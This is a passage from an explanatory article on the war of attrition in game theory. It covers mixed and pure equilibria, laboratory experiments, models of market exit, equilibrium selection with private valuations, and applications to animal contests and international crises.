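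The Japanese government had also tried ordering firms to cut capacity together. In 1985 it had cement makers scrap 30 million of their 129 million tons of capacity, though 25 million tons of that was already idle. A second round removed 10.7 million of the remaining 98 million. Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori (2018), in *Excess Capacity and Effectiveness of Policy Interventions*, found that firms scrapped their inefficient plants, as they had before the policy, and that their markups didn't rise, because the remaining plants ran at almost full capacity. The firms had negotiated their shares of the first cut with the ministry, and some received side payments, so we can't infer from this episode who would have given way without the order.

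## Equilibria in which both sides may fight

Some of Takahashi's cinemas stayed open at a loss, and students in Polak's class paid to fight over small prizes. But in a pure-strategy equilibrium of the basic game, the players never both fight. A fight can happen in equilibrium only if each player is unsure what the other will do, which requires mixed strategies.

### How often to fight

Start with stage 2 and leave out the costs already paid. Suppose player 2 fights with probability p. If player 1 fights, there is a chance p of losing c and a chance 1 − p of winning v. Quitting brings 0. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if the two are worth the same:

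−cp + v(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = v/(v + c).

With v = $10 and c = $5, p is 2/3. If player 2 fought 60% of the time, player 1 would gain an average of $1 by fighting, and so would always fight. At 70%, player 1 would lose an average of 50 cents by fighting, and so would always quit. By the same calculation for player 2, player 1 must also fight with probability 2/3.

Each player's expected payoff in this stage 2 equilibrium is 0, so if both fight in stage 1, each gets −c in expectation. The stage 1 table is therefore identical to the stage 2 table, and both players can fight with probability v/(v + c) in stage 1 as well. Bonatti derives the equilibrium this way and calls the result "full value dissipation", because on average the players spend as much on fighting as they win.

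| What happens, with v = 10 and c = 5 | Probability |
|---|---|
| One player wins in stage 1 | 36/81 |
| Both quit in stage 1 | 9/81 |
| Both fight in stage 1, then one wins | 16/81 |
| Both fight in stage 1, then both quit | 4/81 |
| Both fight twice | 16/81 |

Both players fight in stage 1 with probability 4/9, or 36/81, the sum of the last three rows. The probability that nobody gets the prize is (9 + 4 + 16)/81 = 29/81, or about 36%. The formula on Bonatti's slide comes to 20/81 because it leaves out the case in which both quit in stage 1.

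The slide also claims that an ending without a winner becomes less likely as c rises. With the omitted case included, the probability falls only until c is about $6.50 and then rises, because expensive fights make it more likely that both players quit at once.

The zero payoffs provide a check. Somebody wins the $10 in 52 cases out of 81, so the players together collect $6.42 on average. Each of them pays $5 with probability 36/81 in stage 1 and with probability 16/81 in stage 2, which is $3.21 each and $6.42 together. (The slide's formula for expected costs gives $4.20 each, because it counts the first fight twice whenever there is a second.)

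Raising c makes fights rarer but can increase each player's average spending. At c = $1, there is an 83% chance that both players fight in stage 1, and each spends $1.51 on average. At c = $5, the chance falls to 44%, but average spending rises to $3.21 each.

The probability of fighting is the same in both stages, however much the players have already spent. Bonatti predicts from this that the chance of settling a patent lawsuit doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. In the longer game on The Incidental Economist, with a $5 prize and a fee of $0.75, each player fights with probability p = 0.87 in each round, and the chance of reaching round n + 1 is p²ⁿ. About 6% of fights reach round 11, by which time each player has paid $7.50, more than the prize is worth.

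The version in which players can quit at any moment works the same way. Bulow (2004), in notes that Levin revised, finds that in the mixed equilibrium each player leaves at a constant rate equal to the cost per minute divided by the *rival's* prize. If both prizes are $10 and a minute costs $1, each player has roughly a 10% chance of leaving in any minute. The average fight lasts five minutes, and about one in seven lasts more than ten, in which case even the winner loses money.

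### Five equilibria or nine

Stage 2 has three equilibria: one in which player 1 wins, one in which player 2 wins, and one in which both randomise. We find every subgame-perfect equilibrium by solving stage 1 once for each.

If both players randomise in stage 2, stage 1 has the same table as stage 2 and so the same three equilibria, whatever c is. If both expect player 1 to win stage 2, the pure-strategy analysis still applies. When c is below v, player 1 fights whatever player 2 does, so player 2 quits. When c is above v, there are equilibria in which either player quits and one in which both randomise.

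| What the players expect in stage 2 | Stage 1 equilibria, c below v | Stage 1 equilibria, c above v |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 wins | 1 (player 2 quits) | 3 (player 2 quits, player 1 quits, both randomise) |
| Player 2 wins | 1 (player 1 quits) | 3 (player 1 quits, player 2 quits, both randomise) |
| Both randomise | 3 (player 1 quits, player 2 quits, both randomise) | 3 (player 1 quits, player 2 quits, both randomise) |
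| Total | 5 | 9 |

When the cost of fighting is below v, the game has five subgame-perfect equilibria. Two are pure and one is mixed in both stages. In the other two, one player fights and the other quits in stage 1, but both would randomise if they reached stage 2. Bonatti's slides leave these two out. An observer could not distinguish them from the pure equilibria, because the game ends in stage 1 in all four.

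When c exceeds v, four of the nine subgame-perfect equilibria are pure, one is mixed in both stages, and two are pure in stage 1 and mixed in stage 2. The remaining two are mixed in stage 1 and pure in stage 2, and their probabilities differ between the players. *Game Theory Assignment 2 Solution* lists these probabilities without the working. Suppose v = $10, c = $12 and player 1 would win stage 2.

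- Player 1 gets −$2 from fighting a fighter and $10 from fighting a quitter. For player 1 to be indifferent, player 2 must fight with probability v/c = 5/6.
- Player 2 gets −$12 from fighting a fighter and $10 from fighting a quitter. For player 2 to be indifferent, player 1 must fight with probability v/(v + c) = 5/11.

The player who is certain to lose stage 2 fights more often in stage 1. The two fight each other 38% of the time. When they do, Player 1 collects the $10 but still ends up $2 worse off than by quitting.

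When c = v, there are infinitely many equilibria. If player 1 would win stage 2 and player 2 is certain to fight in stage 1, player 1 gets 0 whether it fights or quits, so it may fight with any probability up to 1/2. Above 1/2, player 2 would prefer to quit. The count of four pure-strategy equilibria at this point leaves out those in which player 1 mixes.

### Whether to expect pure or mixed play

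An analyst who wants a prediction still has to choose among five or nine equilibria, and many analysts start by ignoring the mixed ones. Pure equilibria are easier to find and explain. They also waste nothing, since one player gets $10, whereas in the mixed equilibrium both players get $0 on average.

Players may also use their roles to decide who should yield. If both students know that whoever asked for the presentation slot first usually gets it, the second can quit at once and the first can count on it. The role doesn't have to affect the payoffs. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that when contestants have private information, a visible difference unrelated to payoffs is enough to sustain very unequal behaviour.

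The objection to the pure equilibria is that identical players who meet without roles have no way to settle who quits. A prediction that treats them alike must give both the same plan. None of the basic game's pure equilibria does, so a symmetric equilibrium must be mixed. The survey *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* applies the same argument to animals from a single population and concludes that a stable equilibrium cannot be pure. *War of attrition with implicit time cost* mentions the equilibria in which one side quits immediately, but then studies how a single population evolves.

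One objection to mixed strategies is that people don't roll dice before deciding whether to fight. The Incidental Economist instead interprets p as the proportion of fighters in the population, with everyone else folding. This works for one stage but not for two. If two thirds of people always fought and one third always quit, everybody who reached stage 2 would be a fighter, and fighting in both stages would lose $3.33 on average. The population has to contain three types, with 4/9 playing FF, 2/9 playing FQ and 3/9 quitting at once. Each type then averages $0.

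A deeper objection is that an indifferent player has no reason to choose the right probabilities. Small private differences between players can answer it. Suppose two people play only stage 2, for $10, and each privately knows their own cost, which is equally likely to be any amount between $4.90 and $5.10. In equilibrium, a player fights if their cost is below about $5.03 and quits if it is above. Nobody randomises, but each player faces a rival who fights about two times in three. Amann and Leininger (1996) use this relationship between pure equilibria with private information and mixed equilibria without it to study all-pay auctions, and obtain the war of attrition as a limiting case.

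The argument seems less convincing when players are visibly unequal. Each player's probability of fighting has to make the *other* indifferent between fighting and leaving, so it depends on the other's payoffs. If both prizes are $10 and a fight costs player 1 $4 and player 2 $12, player 1 fights with probability 10/22, or 45%, and player 2 with probability 10/14, or 71%. Player 2 is therefore three times as likely as player 1 to win in any given stage, though most people would expect the player with the higher cost to win less often. Mixed equilibria can also be fragile. *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2022) finds that they disappear when payoffs during the fight vary randomly and the players would get different amounts by leaving.

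So mixed strategies make most sense for players who are alike and have no roles, and pure strategies for players who can tell which of them is supposed to yield. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* tested this distinction with a game like stage 2, in which each player wants to be aggressive if the other is not, and both do badly if both are. Players earned money continuously over 120-second periods, and the payoffs were the same whether they were in one population or two. When they all played each other in a single population, play converged closely to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. When the same people were split into two populations, each facing the other, play clearly moved towards an equilibrium in which the two groups behaved differently.

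### Laboratory wars with hidden costs

Two of the main laboratory studies of the war of attrition gave each player a private cost. In theory, each player then quits at a definite time that depends on their cost, but this time looks random to a rival who doesn't know the cost.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, ran 22 sessions with 282 participants at the University of Mannheim. Two players competed for a prize worth 100 points, and the first to press a button lost. Each player's cost per second was drawn at random from a range that both knew. Most participants played 24 rounds. In equilibrium, with costs between 2.2 and 4.4 points a second, a player whose cost is 3.3 should hold out for about 18 seconds, while a player with the highest possible cost should quit at once.

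Players with higher costs did quit earlier, as the theory predicts. But in this range of costs, they held out for about 18% less time than they should have. Hörisch and Kirchkamp checked several explanations:

- **Collusion.** Most pairs stayed together for six rounds, so they might have learned to go easy on each other. Players who met a new rival every round quit just as early.
- **Inexperience.** Behaviour didn't move towards the equilibrium over the rounds.
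- **The clock.** When players instead wrote down a maximum time in advance, the shortfall was about 8%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Risk aversion would make players quit earlier, but it wouldn't explain why the live clock made a difference. Hörisch and Kirchkamp say they don't know the reason.

They also ran an auction in which the winner pays their own bid instead of the loser's. Players bid about 13% more than the equilibrium amount, which again was not a significant difference but fits earlier experiments. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that average effort was 72% above the prediction in a sample of 30 experiments on lottery contests, where a higher bid raises the chance of winning. The underbidding in Mannheim was surprising given these earlier results.

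Oprea and colleagues found neither too much nor too little fighting. In their 16 sessions, nearly 200 people each played 20 rounds as one of two firms. Both firms earned 100 points a second while they shared the market, and a firm left alone earned 400. Each firm knew only its own costs, and each second there was a 1% chance that the round would end. They analyzed the last ten rounds of each session, leaving out rounds too short for the predicted exit to occur.

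The higher-cost firm left first in 76% of these cases and the lower-cost firm in 18%. In the other 6%, the round ended before either left. When the cost difference was large, the higher-cost firm left first almost every time. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and players earned about as much as they would have in equilibrium.

It made no difference whether staying in the market meant losing money or passing up earnings available elsewhere. A few players drew costs so low that they would make money even while sharing the market, and would never have to leave. In the model, the small chance of drawing such a cost leaves only one symmetric equilibrium, so the prediction for the experiment is sharper than for the basic game.

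More recent work disagrees about the direction of the errors. Kirchkamp and Mill (2021), in *Spite vs. risk*, studied why people bid too much in the sealed-bid form of the war of attrition. Their best explanation was that some players are spiteful and value the rival's loss, and a measure of each player's spite was consistent with their bids. Van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, in *Fight or Flight*, let players wait, flee or start a battle that the stronger one would probably win. Their main predictions held, but some players attacked when waiting would have earned them more.

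In the mixed equilibrium of the basic game, a higher waiting cost c shortens fights. Song and Houser (2025), in *Costly waiting in dynamic contests*, study a three-period contest in which the waiting cost also helps determine which type of equilibrium occurs. When battles are possible only in the last period, a higher waiting cost ends contests earlier, makes battles rarer and makes the weaker player more likely to flee.

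### Laboratory wars with nothing hidden

There is less evidence about fights in which both players know v and c, as they do in the basic game. The volunteering experiment, in which three people knew each other's stakes, is one of the few examples. Oprea and colleagues report that the player who volunteers at once in the subgame-perfect equilibrium did so only 41% of the time.

The largest recent experiment with a known prize is closer to the dollar auction. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people in Britain each play 30 rounds against one fixed opponent for a prize of 100 points. Bids rose in steps of 5, either player could raise at any time, and both paid their own final bids. Of the 1,033 pairs, 362 had two people, and the rest had a person and one of two AI programs trained on human play.

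The typical pair's average closing price was 50 points. If the loser is one step behind at 45, the pair has spent 95 points on a prize of 100, which is close to the mixed equilibrium, where the pair spends the prize's full value on average. But in 14.2% of pairs the average price was above 100, so even the winner usually lost points, and in 3.8% it was 200 or more. Prices fell over the 30 rounds.

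Few people shared the gains by conceding at once. Two players could take turns winning at a low price, a pure equilibrium in which the roles swap each round, and some human pairs did something like this. But both players finished with a profit in only 14.9% of human pairs.

The rules may have encouraged some of the fighting. Participants couldn't lose their own money, since a negative balance meant no bonus, so someone far behind had little reason to stop. Also, more than half of what a typical participant added to the price came from raising their own bid while already ahead, which players in a war of attrition cannot do.

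Ferraz and Houf also varied what they truthfully told players about their opponent. Among players facing the same kind of opponent, the median price was 6.7 points higher for those told that the opponent was or might be a human, and 8.8 points lower for those told that it might be an AI "trained to play optimally". Neither statement changed the rules or the prize, but in a game with several equilibria, it makes sense for players to use such clues to guess whether the rival will give way.

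## Narrowing several pure equilibria to one

Players can use a label on their opponent to judge which equilibrium to expect, but economists more often add a feature to the game and check which equilibria remain. This approach has already narrowed the set of equilibria in the coin-toss game with unequal costs and in the game where demand falls on a known schedule.

### Demand that moves at random

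Firms rarely know when their market will disappear. Georgiadis and colleagues model two firms deciding when to leave a market whose conditions rise and fall at random. The duopoly model in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* can serve as a numerical example.

Two firms each earn X million dollars a year while they share a market. X moves at random, with no trend and an annual volatility of about 32%. A firm that leaves sells its assets and cannot come back. Firm 1's assets sell for $100 million and firm 2's for $110 million. The other firm then earns 2X a year until it leaves too. The interest rate is 10%.

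If firm 1 thought its rival would never leave, it would leave when X fell to $5 million. The $100 million would earn $10 million a year in interest, but firm 1 would accept some losses before leaving because profits may recover. (With a volatility of 18%, recovery is less likely, and firm 1 would leave at $6.7 million.) Firm 2 has more to gain by selling, so it would leave at $5.5 million.

The game has two pure equilibria if X starts high:

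- Firm 2 leaves when X reaches $5.5 million, and firm 1 plans to stay.
- Firm 1 leaves when X reaches $5 million, and firm 2 plans to stay. Firm 2 loses money while X is between $5 million and $5.5 million, but it expects to have the market to itself soon.

Georgiadis and colleagues prove that the first kind of equilibrium always exists and that the second kind exists if the firms are similar enough. In the example, the second kind does not exist when firm 2's assets are worth more than about $141 million. Random demand therefore does not determine which firm leaves first when the firms are nearly alike.

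The second equilibrium also depends on firm 2's doubtful plan to stay whatever happens. Even with no rival, firm 2 would sell up when X fell to $2.75 million. If demand fell steadily, firm 1 could wait for that point, and the argument from declining industries would leave only the first equilibrium. Murto (2004), in *Exit in Duopoly under Uncertainty*, requires firms to leave when they would do so even alone, and shows that more uncertainty can bring back the reversed order of exit. When profits swing widely, firm 1 cannot count on X reaching firm 2's limit soon, and it loses money while it waits. It may do better to leave at its own limit, although it would stay if X were already close to firm 2's. Whether this equilibrium exists depends on how volatile the market is and how unequal the firms are.

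### Whether unequal firms can randomise

Georgiadis and colleagues' main result is about mixed equilibria. Suppose X is $4 million. Firm 1 then gives up $6 million a year by staying, since its assets would otherwise earn $10 million in interest. If firm 2 left, firm 1 would be worth $111.25 million instead of $100 million, a gain of $11.25 million. Firm 1 is therefore indifferent between staying and leaving only if firm 2 leaves at a rate of 6/11.25, or about 0.53 a year.

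In such an equilibrium, each firm would have to randomise at every X below its own limit, which is $5 million for firm 1 and $5.5 million for firm 2. But a firm that is losing money will stay only if the other might leave. At X = $5.2 million, firm 1 would be certain to stay, so firm 2 would leave rather than randomise. Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that there is no mixed equilibrium if the firms' assets differ in value at all.

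This problem has a solution when demand falls steadily. X then passes $5 million only once, and firm 1 can leave at that moment with a probability of, say, 30%. This possibility keeps firm 2 in the market until then. When demand moves at random, X crosses $5 million again and again within any short time after first reaching it, so a 30% chance of leaving at every crossing would make firm 1 certain to leave.

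Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti found a way around this in the paper that supplied the duopoly model. Firm 1's chance of leaving builds up with the time X spends at exactly $5 million, measured by a quantity called local time. The two papers differ in the strategies they allow, although in both a firm's decision depends only on the current X. Georgiadis and colleagues let a firm leave for certain in some range of X, or leave at an ordinary rate, meaning that its chance of leaving in a short period is proportional to the length of the period. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti also allow a strategy under which the chance is proportional to the square root of the length, so a period a hundred times shorter has a tenth of the chance.

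The equations have a solution in the example. Firm 1 may leave whenever X is at $5 million, and firm 2 leaves for certain if X falls to $3.54 million. Because firm 2 plans to hold out that long, firm 1 is indifferent between leaving and staying at $5 million. Firm 1 leaves first about 69% of the time, although its assets are worth less than firm 2's and it has more reason to stay.

The firms waste money in this equilibrium. When X is $5 million, firm 1 is worth $100 million, the same as if it left at once. Firm 2 is worth $119.7 million, compared with $130.25 million in the pure equilibrium where firm 1 leaves at that point. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti prove that all mixed equilibria between unequal players have this general form, in which players randomise only at isolated values of X. So the result of Georgiadis and colleagues is right for the strategies they consider, but it does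 not show that unequal firms never fight.

*Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* proves that, under weak conditions, these games have an equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state, provided that players may randomise. It also gives an example with no such equilibrium in pure strategies, so an analyst can't always rule out mixed ones.

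### When luck helps one side and hurts the other

Gieczewski studies a war of attrition in which the costs of fighting depend on a condition that both sides can see, and a change in that condition helps one side and hurts the other. Market share is such a condition, whereas a shrinking market hurts both firms. Under fairly mild assumptions, the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In it, both sides use pure strategies and fight for a while.

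A small, similar example shows how this can happen. Two ride-sharing companies are in a price war, and the one that lasts longer gains $44 million. Each week, either company is equally likely to gain a step on the other. A company that falls three steps behind runs out of money and has to leave. Until then, each week of fighting costs each company an amount that depends on its position.

| Position | Cost of a week's fighting |
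|---|---|
| two steps ahead | 0 |
| one step ahead | $1 million |
| level | $2 million |
| one step behind | $3 million |
| two steps behind | $4 million |

1. Suppose a company is one step behind and its rival will never leave until forced to. If the company stays until it is two steps behind, it wins one time in five, which is worth $8.8 million, and its costs average $8 million. It gains by staying even against the most stubborn rival possible, so neither company ever leaves when it is only one step behind.
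2. Now suppose a company is two steps behind. The rival will not leave until it is at least two steps behind itself, so being one step behind is worth at most $4 million. Staying another week costs $4 million and gives the company an even chance of getting back to that position, which is worth $2 million. The company leaves.

In the only equilibrium, each company leaves when it falls two steps behind. If they start level, the war lasts at least two weeks. On average, it lasts four weeks and each company spends $8 million. Neither company randomises or knows at the start who will win. If the companies always stayed level, either could leave at once in equilibrium, as in the basic game.

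The argument requires positions so lopsided that one side's choice is obvious. Gieczewski assumes that a player who is far enough ahead gains from fighting, as a firm with most of the market might still make money in a price war. This is less plausible for an army besieging a city, but Gieczewski notes that the results are much the same if the player who is far behind is forced to surrender. He also assumes that the situation does not tend to drift back towards the middle. A company that expected its position to recover by itself would have another reason to stay.

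Gieczewski compares the model with the one by Georgiadis and colleagues. If the size of the market and the firms' shares of it both vary at random, there is still a single equilibrium, and either firm may quit first. In the limit, as the situation changes more and more slowly, the player with the lower cost relative to the prize wins immediately. If the players are evenly matched, some delay remains, though less than in the mixed equilibrium of the classic game.

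Because the equilibrium is unique, Gieczewski can ask what happens if a player can give up part of the prize and fight on for the rest. Giving up part can help a player if it weakens the rival's reason to fight more than the player's own. It never helps when both players value each part of the prize equally, as they would with a pot of money.

### When each player knows only their own prize

Suppose that waiting costs each player $1 a minute and each knows only how much the prize is worth to them. Each player's valuation is exponentially distributed with a mean of $10, so the chance that it exceeds x dollars is e^(−x/10).

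Each player now has a definite time to quit. If staying another minute costs $1 and the rival has a 10% chance of leaving in that minute, staying is worth it for a player with a valuation of $15 but not for one with a valuation of $5. Only a player whose valuation is exactly $10 is indifferent. Since no single rate of leaving can keep players with different valuations indifferent, players leave in order of valuation, lowest first.

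*Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) includes a proof that rules out mixed strategies in this kind of game. Part of the proof shows that a large share of a player's possible valuations can't all lead to the same quitting time after the start. If many of them led player 1 to quit at exactly minute 7, player 2 would not quit at minute 7, whatever their valuation, because staying a second longer would bring a good chance of winning.

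This leaves infinitely many equilibria, one for each positive number γ. In units where the average valuation is 1, player 1 with valuation θ quits at time γθ²/2, and player 2 with valuation θ quits at time θ²/(2γ). If the average is $10 and θ is in dollars, these times are γθ²/20 and θ²/(20γ) minutes.

If γ = 2 and both players have a valuation of $10, player 1 would quit after 10 minutes and player 2 after 2.5 minutes. At minute 10, the player 2 who is about to quit has a valuation of $20, so by these formulas player 2 is leaving at a rate of γ/20, or 10% a minute. Another minute is therefore worth 10% of $10, or $1, to player 1, which is exactly what it costs, so player 1's time is right. Player 2's time is also right, because player 1 is leaving at 10% a minute at minute 2.5.

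| γ | Player 1 with $10 quits after | Player 2 with $10 quits after | Player 2 wins | Average fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 33% | 2.2 minutes |
| 9 | 45 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 10% | 0.9 minutes |

When γ is 1, the player who values the prize more always wins it. When γ is 2, player 2 wins only if their valuation is more than twice player 1's. As γ rises without limit, player 2 quits almost at once, and as γ falls towards zero, player 1 does, so the two familiar pure equilibria are the two ends of a continuous range.

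In each of these equilibria, a player 1 with valuation θ quits at the same moment as a player 2 with valuation γθ. Nothing in the game fixes γ. The equilibrium conditions describe only how quitting times rise with valuations, players who value the prize at almost nothing quit immediately whatever γ is, and at the top of the range there is no last date at which the two sides have to agree. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a similar family of equilibria when valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum.

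If even the lowest valuation is well above zero, the free number can be the share of one player's valuations that lead to quitting at the start, rather than γ. Suppose that all valuations are at least $5 and that the chance of one being above x dollars is 5/x. In one equilibrium, player 1 quits at the start with any valuation below $10, which happens half the time, and player 2 never quits with a valuation of $10 or more. In another, player 1 quits at the start with any valuation below $20, and player 2 never quits with one above about $6.67. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show how to tell from the distribution of valuations which kind of free number there will be.

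### Making long threats costly

The very unequal equilibria survive because a plan to stay for ever costs nothing if the rival leaves first. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, considers three small changes that put a price on such a plan:

- a deadline, after which a coin toss decides who gets the prize
- a small chance that a player will never quit, either through stubbornness or because something prevents it
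- a winner who pays mostly for the time the loser stayed, but also a little for the longer time the winner had planned to stay.

Myatt shows that each change on its own leaves essentially one equilibrium. Suppose there is a small chance that a player never quits, and that every ordinary player 1 would be gone by minute 60. A player 2 who is still there at minute 61 then knows that the rival will never leave, and should quit at once. So the last ordinary players on both sides have to quit at the same time. This condition was missing at the top, and working backwards from it fixes all the earlier quitting times. If the players' valuations come from the same distribution, players with equal valuations quit at the same time in this equilibrium, which means γ = 1 in the exponential example.

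The result is very different if the distributions are even slightly unequal. Myatt proves that as the change to the game shrinks toward zero, the player believed to be weaker quits at once, whatever that player's actual valuation. Player 2 counts as weaker if player 1 is more likely to have a very high valuation, by a factor that keeps growing as the valuation rises. A player with a lower average valuation can therefore be the stronger one if that player's valuations vary more.

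To see why, suppose there is a deadline and both players' valuations are exponentially distributed, with a mean of $15 for player 1 and $10 for player 2. Late in the fight, a player can stay to the end and get the prize half the time, which is worthwhile if their valuation is more than twice the cost of the remaining minutes. This cutoff is the same for both players, and at valuations just below it they quit at the same time. At lower valuations, players who value the prize equally quit at different times. High valuations are rarer for player 2, so for each 1% that we go down in player 2's valuation, we have to go down 1.5% in player 1's to find the one that quits at the same moment. A longer deadline raises the cutoff, so the difference can grow over a wider range of valuations.

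Suppose player 2's valuation is $6.93, which is the median. Player 1's valuation is lower 37% of the time, but with a deadline of 150 minutes player 2 wins only 15% of the time. Player 2's chance of winning falls to 8.5% with a deadline of 1,500 minutes, and to 2.7% with a deadline of 150,000 minutes, which is more than three months.

So the weaker player quits at once only in the limit, and the change must be extremely small for play to come close to it. The same is true of the other two changes. Suppose player 1's valuation is spread evenly between $0 and $10, player 2's is spread evenly between $0 and $8, and player 2's turns out to be $4. Player 2 then values the prize more than player 1 does 40% of the time. If winners pay for 1% of the extra time they had planned, player 2 wins 24% of the time. That falls to 15% if they pay for 0.1%, and to 3% if they pay for one part in a million.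 Myatt concludes that when the change is small but not negligible, the weaker player's exit is rapid rather than instant.

Some fighting remains even in the limit if the two players have the same highest possible valuation. Suppose player 1's valuation is spread evenly between $5 and $10 and player 2's between $0 and $10. Player 2 quits at the start if the prize is worth less than about $3.33 to them. Otherwise player 2 stays longer than a player 1 with the same valuation. Myatt explains this by reputation. Since many player 2s quit at the start, one who stays is more likely to be the kind who never quits.

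Which equilibrium is selected depends on what we add to the game. Myatt's examples give each player the same chance of never quitting. Gieczewski points out that if one player has a tiny chance of never quitting and the other has none, the second must surrender immediately. Nobody is likely to know which of two tiny probabilities is larger. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero also object that a player who fights forever is no longer the rational player that game theory is supposed to study.

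Myatt concludes that if fights between even slightly unequal players end at once, the classic war of attrition cannot explain the long fights we see. Myatt suggests that a weaker player may hold on in the hope that news will change who looks stronger, much as in the ride-sharing example.

### Whether valuations need an upper limit

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that two of the changes, allowing for a player who never quits and charging the winner for some planned time, are mathematically equivalent. A 1% chance of never quitting matches up the two players' valuations in exactly the same way as a 1% charge for planned time.

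They also state in their abstract that these changes select a single equilibrium if and only if there is a highest possible valuation. If so, the changes would select one equilibrium when valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $10 but would leave γ undetermined in the exponential example. This would matter to applied economists, who often use exponential distributions.

However, their proof shows the opposite. Suppose valuations have no upper limit and the winner pays for some planned time. If the two sides' valuations were unevenly matched, every player 1, however high their valuation, would be gone by some finite time, while some player 2s would still be there. Those player 2s would gain nothing by planning to stay longer and would pay for it, so they would all quit at that moment. But quitting times can't bunch in equilibrium. This is the same argument as the one about minute 60,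 and it does not need a highest valuation. A note in the paper's appendix acknowledges this and says that the abstract should be revised. With the correction, both changes select the symmetric equilibrium for every distribution that the players share, which agrees with Myatt's 2005 result.

### When money runs out

If both players know the budgets, equal budgets work exactly like Myatt's deadline, and with unequal budgets the poorer player leaves at once. Usually, though, players don't know each other's budgets. Suppose the prize is worth $10 to both, waiting costs $1 a minute, and each player has a hidden budget that averages $5 and has a 20% chance per minute of running out during the fight. Staying another minute is then worth $2 on average and costs $1, even against a rival who would never choose to quit. So the only equilibrium is for both players to stay until one runs out of money.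 The richer player wins, and the fight lasts 2.5 minutes on average.

With an average budget of $20, the rival's chance of running out is only 5% a minute, which is worth 50 cents. Staying is then worthwhile only if the rival might also choose to quit, and there are again two equilibria in which one player leaves at once. The threshold is an average budget of $10, equal to the prize.

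## Uses in biology, politics and law

Biologists, political scientists and legal scholars all use the war of attrition, but to answer different questions. In a lawsuit, the main question is whether a threat is credible, and a two-stage game with pure strategies is usually enough to answer it. Explaining how long a fight lasts requires randomised strategies or private information, because the players never fight in a pure equilibrium of the basic game.

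### Animals with nothing to tell them apart

Two animals display at each other over a territory worth 10 to each. Displaying lowers each animal's payoff by 1 per minute, and the one that stays longer wins.

Biologists look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) defines as one where, if the whole population adopts it, no mutant can do better. No fixed waiting time is evolutionarily stable, because a mutant that waited a second longer than everyone else would always win.

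The stable strategy is the mixed one found earlier for this prize and cost, with about a 10% chance of leaving in any minute. Any fixed waiting time earns 0 on average against a population playing this strategy, so a rare mutant with a fixed time does exactly as well as everyone else. Its success therefore depends on its rare contests with other mutants. Mutants that always stay for 5 minutes share the prize on average and get 5 − 5 = 0 against each other, but a randomising animal gets about 2.1 against them. The mutants that come closest to succeeding stay for 6.9 minutes and lose 1.9 against each other, while a randomiser breaks even against them. So randomisers do better against every kind of fixed-time mutant than those mutants do against each other.

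Bishop and Cannings (1978) looked for stable equilibria like this in a general symmetric game, without assuming a particular pattern of costs. They also considered animals that value the prize differently and know only their own valuation. Nalebuff and Riley credit them with showing that, if all valuations come from the same distribution, there is an equilibrium in which each animal's valuation determines how long it waits. This removes what Nalebuff and Riley call an unsatisfactory feature of the mixed equilibrium, that the animals gain nothing on average and might as well refuse to compete.

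*Dung Fly Struggles* tested the mixed equilibrium on male flies struggling over females. The struggle times appeared to match the predicted pattern roughly, but not when the data were split into categories. The paper concluded that the contests were clearly unequal and suggested that males judge each other's strength as they struggle. Randomising may therefore explain few contests in which animals can learn about their rivals.

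### Owners and intruders

If one animal owns the territory and the other is intruding, they can use these roles to coordinate on a pure equilibrium. Maynard Smith and Parker argue that a difference like this will usually settle the contest without a serious fight.

Suppose the territory is worth 10 to an owner and 6 to an intruder. As in the game of quitting times, either "owners stay, intruders leave" or the reverse can be an equilibrium if the animals that stay would hold out long enough when challenged, which for owners means at least 6 minutes. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein call what an animal would do if it had to fight its "reserve strategy", and note that a population following either rule never normally shows it. Natural selection therefore does little to keep the reserve long enough. If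 owners' reserves drifted down to 4 minutes, an intruder could wait them out and gain 2.

Occasional mistakes about roles keep the reserve in use and eliminate one of the two equilibria. *The asymmetric war of attrition* (Hammerstein and Parker, 1981) studies contests in which animals can be wrong about their roles. In our example, if each animal misjudges its role 2% of the time, two animals that both think they are the owner will sometimes meet, and neither can tell which is wrong. The territory is worth 8 to each on average, so each leaves at a rate of 1/8 per minute.

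An animal that thinks it is an intruder could try to outlast a supposed owner. Each minute it would have a one in eight chance of winning something worth 6, an expected gain of 0.75, but it would lose 1 by waiting. It does better to leave, and in equilibrium all the supposed intruders are gone within about 19 seconds.

Now suppose that intruders stay and owners leave. An owner that stayed would have a one in eight chance per minute of winning a prize worth 10, an expected gain of 1.25 per minute at a cost of only 1. Owners would therefore stay, so the reverse rule fails. With small mistakes, the role with more to gain relative to its costs wins, and the threshold is where the two roles value the territory equally.

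### Leaders who pay for backing down

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition. At each moment a leader can escalate, back down or attack. A leader who backs down suffers an "audience cost", such as lost support at home, which grows as the public confrontation goes on, while the winner loses nothing by waiting.

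*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) solves the case where both states know all the payoffs. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 10 to each state and a war would cost each 6. The audience cost grows by 2 a month for state 1 and by 1 a month for state 2.

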